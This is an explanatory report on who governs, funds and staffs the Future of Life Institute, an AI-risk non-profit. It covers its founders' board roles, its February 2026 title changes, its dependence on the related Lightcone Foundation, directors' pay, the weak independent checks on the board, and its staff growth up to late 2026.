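# Who runs the Future of Life Institute: board, leaders, money and staff

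## What is the Future of Life Institute, and who has led it?

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a US non-profit that tries to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies, above all artificial intelligence (AI). Its home page also lists biotechnology and nuclear weapons as focus areas. Five people founded FLI in March 2014. It lobbies governments, funds research, runs publicity campaigns and holds conferences. It is probably best known for its open letter of March 2023, which asked AI developers to pause work for six months on systems more powerful than GPT-4. In the FLI press release *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign*, Hardin (2026) put the staff at more than 35 full-time people in the US and Europe and announced a US campaign that could cost up to $8 million.

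FLI is a 501(c)(3) organisation, a legal status named after the section of the US tax code that exempts charities from income tax and lets donors deduct their gifts. A charity of this kind has no owners, and its board of directors is legally responsible for it. The directors approve the budget and main policies, and they appoint and can dismiss the chief executive, but they do not, as directors, run the office from day to day. Officers hold formal posts in the corporation, usually president, secretary (who looks after minutes and records) and treasurer (who oversees the accounts). The chief executive hires and manages the staff and answers to the board. Many non-profits call this person the "executive director", while others use "CEO" for the same job.

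One person at FLI is a director, an officer and an employee at the same time. The title "president" can mean the chair of the board or the chief executive, depending on the non-profit. FLI has used it for two different people, which makes it harder to say who runs the organization.

The longest record of who held which post at FLI is the Form 990, the return that most US charities must file with the tax authority every year. It shows income, spending and assets, and lists the directors, officers and best-paid employees with their pay. ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*, a page in the news organisation's database of charity filings, has the names and titles from FLI's returns for every year from 2014 to 2024. The form gives titles but doesn't show who makes which decisions, and it comes out late because a charity files each year's return during the following year.

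### The five founders

The five founders still made up the whole board in July 2026, according to a copy of the Future of Life Institute's team page, *Our people*, saved that month. ProPublica's summaries list no other director in any year.

Max Tegmark is a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where he researches physics and AI. He wrote the bestseller *Life 3.0*. His profile on FLI's website, Future of Life Institute's *Max Tegmark*, lists one of his current subjects as mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what goes on inside a trained AI model.

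Meia Chita-Tegmark is Max Tegmark's wife, according to his biography for SCAI, a Singapore conference on AI (*Max TEGMARK*, 2025). She was a postdoctoral scholar at Tufts University, according to a March 2022 copy of Wikipedia's *Future of Life Institute*.

Viktoriya Krakovna appears in the same article as a research scientist at DeepMind, the AI laboratory that is now Google DeepMind.

Jaan Tallinn helped create Skype and was an early investor in DeepMind (SiliconANGLE, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio sign statement urging suspension of AGI development*, 2025). So both he and Krakovna have had a personal tie to the kind of company FLI wants governments to regulate.

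Anthony Aguirre is a theoretical physicist at the University of California, Santa Cruz. The OECD's profile, *Anthony Aguirre*, lists him as president of two other organisations that he co-founded: Metaculus, a website where people forecast events in science and technology, and the Foundational Questions Institute, which supports research in fundamental physics. Tegmark also co-founded the Foundational Questions Institute with him.

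(The spelling of names varies. FLI's recent tax returns have "Mihaela" for Meia, and the team page has "Victoria" for Viktoriya.)

Aguirre described FLI's beginnings to Filan (2025) on the AI safety podcast AXRP. He, Tegmark and a few others had started to think about the long-term future when AI was only beginning to work, and he remembered the subject as "pleasantly abstract". He launched Metaculus at the same time, partly as a service to FLI. He said it has been of "surprisingly little" use there, because framing a precise question helps but the exact probability hardly ever changes a decision.

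### The Scientific Advisory Board

FLI also used to have a second board, the Scientific Advisory Board, whose members were much more famous. The 2022 copy of the Wikipedia article says it had 14 members, including the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Francesca Rossi, the biologist George Church, the physicist Frank Wilczek, the actors Alan Alda and Morgan Freeman, and Elon Musk, whose $10 million gift paid for FLI's first round of research grants in 2015. Stephen Hawking was a member until his death in 2018. The article's source for the membership is an FLI page that an editor looked up in April 2020, so the count of 14 may be two years older than the copy.

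An advisory board normally has no legal power. Its members give advice and lend their names, but they don't vote on the budget or choose the chief executive. ProPublica's summaries of FLI's tax returns from 2014 to 2024 don't list Musk or any other adviser as a director or officer. Musk was a donor and an adviser, but on this evidence he never sat on FLI's governing board.

By July 2026 the team page listed no advisory board. It is unclear whether FLI formally dissolved the board or only stopped listing it. The change could have come at any time after the membership list that Wikipedia's editors used.

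### Offices, year by year

The rows up to 2024 come from FLI's Form 990 tax returns. No return covers 2026 yet, but FLI's team page and the German parliament's lobby register do. Foreign organisations that seek to influence German politicians declare in the register who represents them. FLI's entry, the Bundestag's *Future of Life Institute* (2026), dates from 30 June.

| Year | Tegmark | Aguirre | Chita-Tegmark | Krakovna | Tallinn |
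|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014–2019 | President | Director | Treasurer | Secretary | Director |
| 2020 | President | Secretary | Treasurer | Not listed | Not listed |
| 2021 | President | Secretary | Treasurer | Director | Director |
| 2022 | Board president | Executive director and board secretary | Board treasurer | Director | Director |
| 2023 | President | Executive director and board treasurer | Board secretary | Director | Director |
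| 2024 | President | Executive director and board secretary | Board secretary | Director | Director |
| June 2026, Bundestag register | President | Treasurer | Secretary | Not listed | Not listed |
| July 2026, Future of Life Institute team page | Founder and chair | President and CEO | Board secretary | Director | Director |

The leadership did not change for six years, until Aguirre replaced Krakovna as secretary in 2020. The summary for that year lists only three people, leaving out Krakovna and Tallinn. Both are listed as directors in 2021, so it is more likely that the 2020 list is incomplete than that both resigned and soon returned.

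The bigger step came in the return for 2022, which lists Aguirre as executive director for the first time. FLI had received a very large gift in 2021, and that year's return is the first to show any pay for a director (a modest sum, to Aguirre). Aguirre told Filan that FLI took on more of an advocacy role starting with the open letter of early 2023. The filings suggest that he became executive director after the gift but before the letter, which would mean the post was not a response to the campaigning. However, FLI would have filed the 2022 return during 2023, so the title could date from then.

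The 2024 return lists both Aguirre and Chita-Tegmark as board secretary and lists no treasurer. This looks like a mistake in the form, because the 2023 return and the German register in 2026 both list Aguirre as treasurer and Chita-Tegmark as secretary. Aguirre's biography on FLI's website also lists him as secretary of the board, but that text could easily date from 2022, when he held that role.

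### The change of titles in February 2026

Tegmark was still president throughout 2025. He has that title in the Singapore biography of April and in an AFP report of 22 October carried by SpaceDaily. FLI was still using the old titles for both men in its newsletter of 2 February 2026, Future of Life Institute's *85 seconds to disaster, while AI CEOs play chicken* (2026), which refers to "FLI President Max Tegmark" and "Executive Director Anthony Aguirre".

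One week later, on 9 February, Hardin quoted Aguirre as "CEO of the Future of Life Institute". Future of Life Institute's *Statement from Max Tegmark on the Department of War’s ultimatum* (2026), issued on 27 February, called Tegmark "Founder and Chair". The newsletter of 1 March, Future of Life Institute's *DoW vs. Anthropic*, still used his old title, president. Aguirre had the full new title, "President and CEO", by 16 April, when Future of Life Institute's *FLI’s President and CEO on Trump’s support for an AI ‘kill switch’* (2026) was published.

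AFP called Tegmark "founder and chair" on 4 March in *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026). This outside date is useful because an organisation can edit its old press releases without leaving a trace. The best estimate is that FLI began using the new titles in public between 2 and 9 February 2026 and took some weeks to apply them everywhere. The board may have made the decision earlier. FLI appears not to have announced it, and neither the February nor the March newsletter mentions it.

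At the end of June, more than four months after the switch, FLI's entry in the German register still listed Tegmark as president and Aguirre as treasurer. Somebody at FLI may have renewed the entry without updating the names, as it looks hastily completed (it misspells Campbell, the Californian town in FLI's address). Or the register may be right about the corporate offices, with Tegmark still president under FLI's own rules while "President and CEO" is Aguirre's job title. Carelessness seems more likely, but that is a guess. FLI's Form 990 for 2026, which should appear in 2027, will be the first tax return to cover the change.

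The dates on FLI's website and on stored copies of its pages can be misleading. Future of Life Institute's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* is a press release that accompanied a statement on superintelligence, which SiliconANGLE reported on the day it came out, 22 October 2025. In a November 2026 copy of Future of Life Institute's *Media room*, the release is dated 27 March 2026, seven weeks after Aguirre became CEO, although it gives his title as "co-founder and Executive Director". One copy of the Future of Life Institute newsletter page is dated 1 April 2026 but shows the issue of 1 September as the latest edition. FLI's staff also update pages in pieces, so Future of Life Institute's *Anthony Aguirre* has "President and CEO" at the top and "Executive Director & Secretary of the Board" in the biography just below.

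### What the two men do now

The titles FLI gave its two leaders in 2026 probably changed little for the staff, because both men seem to have been doing the matching work already. Aguirre had been executive director for several years, and he told Filan in early 2025 that he did the job "pretty much full-time", alongside his professorship, his students and Metaculus. The team page lists him at the head of the staff, and he is the only board member among them. The heads of policy, communications and operations presumably reported to him before the change and still do. Tegmark's title in the 2022 return, "board president", suggests that he was already chairing the board rather than managing the office.

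The new titles do make it clearer who speaks for the institute as its chief executive. Aguirre issued FLI's response when President Trump endorsed a "kill switch" for AI in April. In June, the Future of Life Institute (2026) published his reply to a warning from the AI company Anthropic about AI systems that improve themselves. In September, Scripps News' *Millions back demand for human control of AI as safety debate intensifies* (2026) identified him as FLI's CEO. The Future of Life Institute media page also carries a response from Mark Brakel, the director of policy, to a joint statement by heads of state in September, and a comment from Michael Kleinman, who leads US policy, on the Senate election results in November.

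Tegmark is still active at FLI. In January 2026 he represented it at the World Economic Forum in Davos, where he discussed AI governance with the historian Yuval Noah Harari, and in the following weeks he joined a round table on AI policy with Ron DeSantis, the governor of Florida. After the change of titles he helped to coordinate the Pro-Human AI Declaration, a set of 34 principles. AFP reported that its backers included the conservative Steve Bannon as well as progressives, labour unions and faith groups. The Bundestag entry lists him, with Brakel and Anna Hehir of the policy staff, as one of three people who lobby German politicians for FLI in person. He also still holds his post at MIT.

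Tegmark also remains formally above Aguirre, because the chair of a non-profit leads the board that appoints and can remove the chief executive. On paper, Aguirre answers to Tegmark and the three other founders, though he is also a director.

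## Who controls the money, and what checks are there on the board?

Nearly all of FLI's income now comes from the Lightcone Foundation, a charity that FLI set up in 2022. The money originally came from one man's gift in 2021. Lightcone's board in 2022 consisted of Tegmark, Aguirre, Chita-Tegmark and Tallinn, so four of FLI's five directors also ran its main donor.

### The Buterin gift

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave FLI cryptocurrency worth $665.8 million, according to InfluenceWatch, a website that profiles US non-profits. FLI had raised less than $500,000 in all of 2020. ProPublica's summary of FLI's 2021 tax return lists contributions of $670.5 million, so all other donors together gave less than $5 million that year.

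FLI never had that much to spend. Accountants value a gift on the day it arrives, and the 2021 return shows a $123.6 million loss on asset sales, presumably because the cryptocurrency fell in price before FLI could sell it. FLI's net assets (what it owned minus what it owed) were $537.1 million at the end of the year.

Twelve months later they had fallen to $11.6 million. Future of Life Institute's *Statements of Financial Position*, which covers 2022 and 2023, shows that the fall came mostly from $372.7 million in grants and $150.8 million in investment losses in 2022. FLI's running costs were only $6.3 million.

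| Year | Contributions | Of which from Lightcone | Spending, including grants | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $0.5m | – | $0.5m | $2.4m |
| 2021 | $670.5m | – | $16.1m | $537.1m |
| 2022 | $0.02m | – | $379.0m | $11.6m |
| 2023 | $4.9m | $4.25m | $16.3m | $1.2m |
| 2024 | $21.1m | $21.05m | $17.4m | $5.1m |
| 2025 | $45.2m | $45.2m | $46.2m | $4.3m |

### Who received the $372.7 million?

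About half of it went to two new charities of FLI's own. Kindora, a company that helps non-profits find funders, lists US grants from FLI's tax returns, including $162,587,667 to establish the Lightcone Foundation and $25,025,000 to establish and fund the Future of Life Foundation. Kindora dates both grants to 2025, which must be wrong. Lightcone's 2022 return, reproduced by the charity database Siviq, shows the same $162,587,667 coming in, and Cause IQ, another charity database, shows the Future of Life Foundation receiving $25,025,000 in 2022.

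FLI seems to have made only three other US grants in 2022. Grantable, a grant-search site, counts five in all, and its totals for the neighbouring years are consistent with the other three being $2.95 million to the Improve the News Foundation, $1.1 million to launch a biodiversity project called Wise Ancestors, and $162,000 for AI fellowships. The five add up to $191.8 million.

The remaining $181 million or so almost certainly went abroad, because a US charity has to name the US organisations it supports, while FLI's returns break down foreign grants by region. The most likely recipient is Future of Life Institute Europe in Geneva, which Lightcone's 2022 return lists as a related organisation whose activity is grantmaking. This is an inference, as no filing cited here records the transfer. If it is right, about 99% of FLI's 2022 giving stayed within its own group. FLI's web page for that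 year, *2022 Grants*, does not settle the question because it covers only "some of the institutional grants".

### Lightcone and the other related organisations

The Lightcone Foundation is a 501(c)(3) charity in Sparks, Nevada. (It is separate from Lightcone Infrastructure, the non-profit behind the web forum LessWrong.) The foundation's 2022 tax return lists no employees. It ended that year with $147.7 million, all of which it must use for purposes set by the donor, FLI. Kindora's *Lightcone Foundation* puts its assets at $174.4 million in a later return, probably the one for 2024. If Lightcone repeated its 2025 grant to FLI every year, that money would last a little under four years, ignoring investment gains and Lightcone's other grants.

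According to its 2024 return on Siviq, FLI's mission is to support the Future of Life Foundation, a lesser-known body eight years younger than FLI. FLI files as a "supporting organisation", a charity that exists to help another named charity. It ticked the box for Type II, which means the same people control both bodies, and confirmed that most of its directors also made up most of the foundation's board.

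The filings give no reason for this, but tax law probably explains it. A charity that gets its money from one donor normally counts as a private foundation, and private foundations pay tax on their investment income and can do almost no lobbying. A supporting organisation avoids those rules.

Future of Life Institute's *Financial Statements*, the audited accounts for 2025, name eight related organisations:

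| Organisation | Purpose | Legal type | Directors or officers on record | Money shared with FLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightcone Foundation | Grants supporting the Future of Life Foundation's mission | US charity, Nevada | Tegmark, Aguirre, Chita-Tegmark, Tallinn (2022) | Gave FLI $45.2m in 2025 |
| Future of Life Foundation | Research and grantmaking | US charity, California | Aguirre, Chita-Tegmark, Tallinn | Owed FLI $959,308; FLI owed it $430,343 |
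| Beneficial AI Foundation | Helping to make AI beneficial | US charity, Delaware | Not given | Owed FLI $163,034 |
| Future of Life Action and Research | Not given | Non-profit | Aguirre | Owed FLI $2,883 |
| Future of Life Europe | Not given | Non-profit | Aguirre | None shown |
| Future of Life Asia | Not given | Non-profit | Aguirre | None shown |
| Windfall Trust | Policy research and scenario planning; began as an FLI project in 2024 | Non-profit | Aguirre | None shown |
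| Wise Ancestors | Conserving biodiversity | US charity, California | Aguirre | $169,000 grant from FLI in 2024 |

The debts are balances at the end of 2025. FLI had paid salaries and other costs for three of the organisations under cost-sharing agreements, and the Future of Life Foundation had paid consulting fees for FLI. It is unclear whether the audit's Future of Life Europe is the Geneva body from 2022 under a shorter name.

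The column of directors is certainly incomplete. The audit lists only the boards on which FLI's executive director sits, which makes the overlap look limited to one person. Lightcone's 2022 return shows three more FLI directors on its board. Cause IQ lists Aguirre as president and Chita-Tegmark as treasurer of the Future of Life Foundation. Longterm Wiki's *Future Of Life Foundation*, a machine-written summary of the filings, adds Tallinn as a director and Tegmark as a former president.

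Lightcone's return for 2022 also listed the Improve the News Foundation, the Civil Liberties Foundation and the Social AI Research Institute as related organisations. Improve the News has received $8.3 million from FLI since 2021 and another $8.0 million from Lightcone.

Some of the group's money goes through another charity before it reaches its final recipients. FLI gave $10 million to the Silicon Valley Community Foundation in 2021, and Lightcone gave it another $10 million in 2022 and $10.75 million in the following years. Lightcone's 2022 grant went into a donor-advised fund, an account at another charity from which the giver recommends grants, so the final recipients don't appear in Lightcone's tax return.

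Future of Life Institute's *2023 Annual Report* (2025) fills part of this gap by listing more than $8.5 million in recommended grants to outside groups, including $1.9 million for the research organisation FAR AI and $1.4 million for a team at the Alignment Research Center that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Neither grant is on Kindora's list of FLI's US grants. Anyone relying on the returns alone would conclude that FLI gave very little to AI safety research that year.

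### Was FLI's income in 2024 $85,000 or $21.1 million?

The Future of Life Institute reports on its *Finances* web page that it received $85,000 from "individual and new donors" in 2024 and that its endowment covered the rest of the year's $17 million in spending. Its *Audited Financial Statements* for the same year show $21.1 million in contributions, about 250 times the $85,000 reported on the web page.

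Both figures are correct. The 2024 return splits the contributions into $21,050,000 from related organisations and $86,620 from everyone else, and Kindora lists a Lightcone grant to FLI for the same amount as the first figure. Lightcone gave FLI investments, which FLI sold as it needed cash. On its website, FLI treats Lightcone's money as its own savings and doesn't count the transfer as income, whereas the accountants treat Lightcone as a separate legal entity and count the transfer as a donation.

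The website's version reasonably describes where the money came from, since it was FLI's until 2022, but is misleading about who owns it now. FLI started 2024 with net assets of $1.2 million, which would have covered less than a month of that year's spending. It stated on its tax form that it held no endowment, directly or through a related organisation. The finances page never mentions Lightcone, so a reader would not learn that a separate board decides how much FLI gets.

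FLI's dependence on a single donor grew in 2025, when Lightcone gave $45,197,838 and all other donors together gave $36,821. The auditors noted that one donor had supplied 99% of the year's income. FLI ended the year with enough money for about five weeks at its 2025 rate of spending, or under three months if it stopped making grants. FLI also says on its finances page that it "continually" aims to diversify its funding, but its 2025 accounts state that it did no fundraising that year.

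### Directors' pay

These are the directors' basic earnings in ProPublica's summaries, without benefits:

| Year | Tegmark | Aguirre | Chita-Tegmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014–2020 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 2021 | $0 | $62,118 | $0 |
| 2022 | $466,421 | $391,144 | $91,827 |
| 2023 | $409,755, from a related organisation | $466,686 | $27,077 |
| 2024 | $457,840, from a related organisation | $474,839 | $0 |

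Tallinn and Krakovna have been paid nothing in any year. The summaries don't name the organisation that paid Tegmark in 2023 and 2024. According to the return, Tegmark worked about 16 hours a week for FLI in 2024 and Aguirre worked 38.

In 2025 FLI paid one director $470,826 through the payroll and paid $333,185 in consulting fees to another, or possibly to the same one, since the accounts don't name them. The salary is almost certainly Aguirre's, because he was the only director on the payroll the year before and was paid nearly the same amount. The consulting fees seem more likely to have gone to Tegmark or Chita-Tegmark than to the two directors who have never taken any money, but this is a guess. The Form 990 for 2025 should show who received them.

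FLI's top officer is paid more than those at 91% of similar US non-profits, according to Siviq. According to FLI's 2024 return, a subcommittee of independent directors sets salaries and compares them with those at other non-profits of the same size and with each person's previous earnings. FLI counts only two of its five directors as independent, so the subcommittee can have at most two members.

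### How strong are the checks?

According to FLI's 2024 return, it has no members who elect directors, and nobody outside the board has to approve the board's decisions. The founders still hold all five board seats.

The return doesn't name the two independent directors, but they must be Tallinn and Krakovna, since the other three are the married couple and the paid chief executive. Tallinn and Krakovna each gave FLI about one hour a week in 2024, which is enough for board meetings and reading the accounts but probably not much else.

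FLI's finances page links to its written conflict-of-interest policy. Directors and officers file a disclosure statement every year, and the whole board reviews the statements. In 2024 it found no conflicts. In its tax return for that year, FLI disclosed that two board members are related and reported accepting $21 million from a foundation whose known directors were all FLI directors. This can be consistent with the board's finding, because such policies are mostly meant to stop private gain, and a person who sits unpaid on the boards of two charities with the same mission gains nothing when one funds the other. The review is weak, however, because three of the five reviewers have been paid by FLI, and two of those three are married to each other.

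FLI states that Buterin has no formal or informal role in its decisions. The claim about a formal role is well supported, since he is not listed as a director or officer in any of FLI's tax returns or on the boards in the table above. His gift was unconditional, according to the finances page, so he gave up the usual way for a large donor to keep some control. An informal role would not appear in a tax return, but there is no sign of one.

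FLI also refuses money from Big Tech and from companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of work). Outsiders can't check this directly, because donors' names are blacked out in the public copy of the tax return. But less than $37,000 came from outside the group in 2025, so a company had hardly any chance to buy influence.

The rule covers donations but not directors. The Wikipedia article calls Krakovna a DeepMind research scientist but gives no date, and it is unconfirmed whether she still works there. If she does, an employee of an AI company helps decide FLI's policy positions. This doesn't seem to have softened FLI's stance, since its 2023 letter called for a pause that would have applied to DeepMind too.

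The outside audit is the only check that the founders don't carry out themselves. On 16 June 2026, the auditors gave the 2025 accounts a clean opinion, meaning they found the figures fair in all material respects. They said they were not giving an opinion on whether FLI's internal controls work, and auditors don't judge whether a grant was wise or a salary too high.

### The Nya Dagbladet grant

The best-known failure of FLI's checks involved a small sum, $100,000, which FLI offered before January 2023 to a foundation set up by *Nya Dagbladet*, a far-right Swedish online newspaper. The Swedish magazine Expo reported the offer on 13 January 2023 under a headline that called the recipient a "pro-nazi group", and Vice followed on 19 January.

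Tegmark replied that FLI had not known about the newspaper's positions when it offered the grant. He said FLI learned of them a few months later through due diligence, the background checks a funder makes on a recipient, and immediately revoked the grant.

Even on that account, FLI was wrong to promise the money before looking into the recipient. A newspaper publishes its views, so an hour reading its website should have been enough to learn them. The conflict-of-interest policy was no safeguard either, because it covers directors' interests, not the character of grantees.

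Neither the tax returns nor the finances page makes clear who proposed the grant or whether all five directors approved it, and both are important. The finances page also doesn't describe how FLI vets recipients, so it is unclear whether FLI now finishes its checks before making an offer. Journalists brought the case to light. The tax returns would not have done so, because FLI withdrew the grant, and the returns show foreign grants only by region in any case.

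### Does Elon Musk steer FLI?

In their headlines about the Swedish grant, Expo called FLI "Elon Musk-funded" and Vice called it "Elon Musk-Backed". Margaret Mitchell made a broader charge after the open letter of March 2023, which Musk signed. Mitchell, who co-wrote a research paper cited in the letter, said the letter put forward "a narrative on AI that benefits the supporters of FLI".

The charge has some basis in the early years. FLI received about $13.5 million in contributions from 2014 to 2020, so Musk's $10 million would be most of that if it all passed through FLI's accounts. Institutional donors gave far less. For example, the Effective Altruism Forum lists $1.9 million from the funder Open Philanthropy. But Buterin's gift was more than 60 times Musk's, and since then FLI has had no financial need to please Musk or any other outside donor.

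FLI says on its finances page that donors do not influence its positions, "with the exception of Jaan Tallinn". It is right to make that exception, because Tallinn both gives money and votes on policy, so he clearly has influence. But FLI does not make an exception for the Lightcone Foundation, which supplies 99% of its income and whose known directors all sit on FLI's board.

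## How did a volunteer group become a staff of about forty?

FLI paid no salaries until 2021, according to its tax returns. It used money from Buterin's gift to build a staff of about 20 by the end of 2022, then added about 15 more people between the end of 2024 and May 2026. Its team page listed 40 people in November 2026.

### The years without salaries

Volunteers ran FLI at first, and Krakovna coordinated them, according to FLI's *About us*. In its *2015 Annual Report* (2016), FLI told donors that their gifts went into results rather than administration because its people were "almost all volunteers working for free".

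Some of the volunteers did skilled work for years. Eric Gastfriend led a team of Japanese speakers who translated FLI's research priorities for a Japanese AI journal, and Jacob Beebe helped recruit Russian translators and ran FLI's Russian social media, according to FLI's *2017 Annual Report* (2018). Na Li built a group that produced more than 30 Chinese translations, according to FLI's *2018 Annual Report* (2019). FLI honoured all three as volunteers of the year, but its *Past Volunteers* list of eleven people is incomplete because it includes none of them.

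FLI also had a small core team with job titles. On an FLI podcast about the events of 2016, Ariel Conn introduced herself as director of media and communications and Richard Mallah as director of AI projects. Lucas Perry and David Stanley were project coordinators, and Stanley had also taken responsibility for the volunteers. Krakovna said on the same podcast that she had recently started a job at Google DeepMind. By 2018 the core team had six members: Conn, Mallah, Perry, Stanley, Tucker Davey and Jessica Cussins.

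It's unlikely that all six worked for nothing. In her Future of Life Institute profile, *Ariel Conn*, Conn described her work as a satisfying job. The Form 990 lists salaries and contractors' fees separately, so FLI could have paid the core team as contractors while reporting no wages, and it probably did so for at least some of them. But it can't have had much money for this by 2020, when it spent only $469,000 in total.

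### The growth in numbers

The pay figures up to 2024 in the first two columns come from ProPublica's summaries of the tax returns, and the payroll figures come from the audited accounts. The headcounts all include Aguirre and come from the staff lists in FLI's annual reports or, for 2026, from its team page.

| Year | Pay of directors and officers | Pay of other staff | Audited payroll (from 2023) | People listed |
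|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $0 | $0 | – | – |
| 2021 | $62,118 | $129,158 | – | – |
| 2022 | $949,392 | $1,108,030 | – | 20 |
| 2023 | $507,587 | $2,044,672 | $2,588,551 | 22 |
| 2024 | $513,622 | $2,319,089 | $3,563,277 | 23 |
| 2025 | – | – | $5,018,628 | – |
| 2026 | – | – | – | 38 in May and July, 40 in September and November |

Future of Life Institute's *2022 Annual Report* (2023) describes FLI in 2021 as a "largely volunteer-run organization with a bare handful of staff". Jared Brown, its director of US and international policy, earned $124,136 that year. This was 96% of the wages FLI paid to people other than its directors, so he was close to being its only salaried employee. The other staff were presumably contractors.

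Total pay then rose from $0.19 million to $2.06 million in 2022. This overstates the growth of the staff, because 46% of the 2022 figure went to three directors (Tegmark, Aguirre and Chita-Tegmark). Still, *FLI February 2022 Newsletter* (Jones, 2022) advertised five vacancies, including a policy analyst in Brussels and a podcast host. FLI also reorganised that year and set up a division to study possible futures.

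It is unclear how fast pay grew in 2024. It rose 11% according to FLI's tax returns (Form 990) and 38% according to its audited accounts. "Payroll" in the audits probably includes payroll taxes and benefits that the tax returns mostly list on separate lines. But that doesn't explain why the two totals differ by only 1% in 2023 and by 26% in 2024. FLI may have changed how it classifies its costs.

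Either way, the list had only one more person at the end. Part of the increase went to senior staff who were already there. Ben Eisenpress, the director of operations, earned 52% more in 2024 than in 2023, and Landon Klein, the director of US policy, earned 41% more. Both may have started partway through 2023, which would make their raises look bigger than they were.

Payroll grew by another 41% in 2025, and this time headcount grew too. Future of Life Institute's *Archives* dates four of the new profiles, Yannick Muehlhaeuser's to 30 October 2025 and those of James Petrie, Josie Antona and Sabina Nong to mid-November. FLI announced in February 2026 that it had more than 35 full-time staff, which is consistent with the 38 names on its team page in May.

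The team page listed 40 people in September 2026. That figure counts part-time staff as well as full-time, and at least one person on the page, Mallah, works part-time for FLI. The "About us" page is a worse guide, since it still gave the staff as "20+" that month.

### The four departments

Policy is by far the largest department. The Future of Life Institute's team page of 22 November 2026 lists 23 people in it, under Mark Brakel, the global director of policy. They write research papers and recommendations, advise governments and lobby for laws. They also produce the AI Safety Index, in which a panel of outside experts grades AI companies on their safety practices. Michael Kleinman heads US policy, and Anna Hehir leads the work on military AI.

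Emilia Javorsky heads the three-person Futures team. It uses contests, films, research grants and partnerships to try to work out what a good future with advanced technology would look like and how to get there. In 2022 it offered $100,000 in prizes for detailed descriptions of a plausible and hopeful 2045, and received 144 entries. It later gave ten researchers $15,000 each to study how AI might affect poverty, health, energy and climate change, according to FLI's *2024 Annual Report* (2026).

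Communications has six people under Ben Cumming. They deal with journalists, place opinion articles, work with influencers, and run the podcast and newsletter. The newsletter had 40,000 readers in 2023 and now has more than 70,000, according to the website. The division between Communications and Futures is unclear. FLI's annual reports list the Future of Life Award, a prize for people who made the world safer without getting much credit, under Futures, while Future of Life Institute's *Communications* lists it under Communications.

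Eisenpress heads operations and grants, which has seven people, including a head of finance, a people operations lead and an "impact evaluator". Only one of them, Andrea Berman, has "grants" in her title, as she did in 2022. FLI's grants to other charities rose from $7.3 million in 2024 to $26.7 million in 2025, according to its accounts. The team is small for that amount of money, though outside reviewers may do much of the assessment, and a few large grants take less work than many small ones.

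### Richard Mallah and Emilia Javorsky

Mallah is the last member of the 2018 core team still at FLI. He joined in 2014, according to CARMA's *Our team*, after a career in industry that included running risk management systems at the asset manager BlackRock during the financial crisis. FLI's *2015 a year in review* describes how he went to a conference in Berlin that year to collect signatures for FLI's open letter against autonomous weapons.

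Richard Mallah was director of AI projects by the end of 2016, and part of his job was to map the field of AI safety research. According to his Future of Life Institute biography, *Richard Mallah*, that work led a separate body, the Consortium on the Landscape of AI Safety, to recruit him as its executive director in 2021. FLI's staff lists give his title as "Technical AI Consultant" for 2022 and "Principal AI Safety Strategist" for 2023, and he has kept the second title since.

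Mallah's role at FLI is smaller than his title suggests. CARMA, the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, which he founded and leads, describes his FLI post as "a part-time hat". CARMA has its own research staff and lists Aguirre on its team page. Mallah has never managed a department under FLI's present structure, and in 2026 FLI's team page lists him in policy, with colleagues who mostly joined a decade after he did.

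Javorsky is a physician and scientist who develops medical technologies and a mentor at Harvard's Wyss Institute, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Emilia Javorsky MD, MPH*. An undated profile, Long Now Boston's *Emilia Javorsky*, gives her earlier title at FLI as director of grants and multistakeholder engagements. Around January 2022, an FLI newsletter described her as the leader of its advocacy against lethal autonomous weapons. She had just told Politico that the UN forum on the subject was "utterly incapable" of dealing with the problem.

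Later that year Javorsky became the first director of the new Futures programme, and the same staff list gives Hehir's title as programme manager for autonomous weapons. Javorsky had been trying to stop one technology, and her new job was to describe what people might want from technology in general. Her medical training is still useful there. On a Future of Life Institute podcast she discussed her essay on AI and cancer, in which she argues that poor data and bad incentives hold back cures more than a lack of intelligence does.

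She was FLI's best-paid employee after Aguirre in both 2023 and 2024, and earned $260,134 in 2024. Brakel, whose department is several times larger than hers, earned $182,853. The two salaries aren't quite comparable, because pay for this kind of work tends to be lower in Europe than in the US.

### Who left, and who replaced them

The annual reports don't give dates or reasons for departures, but the staff lists narrow down the dates.

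| Post | Earlier holder | Later holder |
|---|---|---|
| Head of US policy | Jared Brown (2021 and 2022), then Landon Klein (2023 and 2024) | Michael Kleinman, by May 2026 |
| Head of communications | Blake Pierson (2022 and 2023) | Ben Cumming, from 2023 |
| Head of operations | Blake Pierson (2022 and 2023) | Ben Eisenpress, from 2023 |

Brown's job covered international policy as well, and in 2022 he and Brakel were both "director of policy". After Brown left, Brakel held that title alone, and Klein took over American policy. Pierson ran communications, outreach and operations, and earned $131,491 in 2022. By 2024 FLI was paying Cumming $201,500 and Eisenpress $222,253 for the work Pierson had done alone. FLI's 2023 list includes all three, so Pierson probably handed the job over rather than leaving suddenly.

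Klein left between the 2024 list and May 2026. By then FLI had two senior people whose jobs overlap with his old one: Jason Van Beek, the chief government affairs officer, and Dalia Hashad, the chief state affairs officer. The team page doesn't show whether they report to Kleinman or to Brakel directly.

Turnover has been high for such a new staff. Eight of the 19 people on the 2022 list (leaving out Aguirre) were still on staff in November 2026. Of the 39 people working under Aguirre that month, 24 had joined since the 2024 list, 16 of them in policy.

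The latest staff changes came in the autumn of 2026. The Future of Life Institute's team page of 28 September still listed Anna Yelizarova (special projects lead), Andrew Shanahan (editor) and Taylor Jones (design and web manager), but all three had gone by 22 November. Yelizarova and Jones had been at FLI since at least 2022. The newcomers were Elyse Fulcher (a designer who has presumably taken over part of Jones's job), Madeline Southwell (communications associate) and Ashima Singh (policy fellow). Another fellow, Éle Donegan, had arrived between July and September.

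Yelizarova may have moved to the Windfall Trust, the former FLI project. The move would fit her job title, but her role in founding the trust is unconfirmed.

### New jobs and a bigger marketing budget

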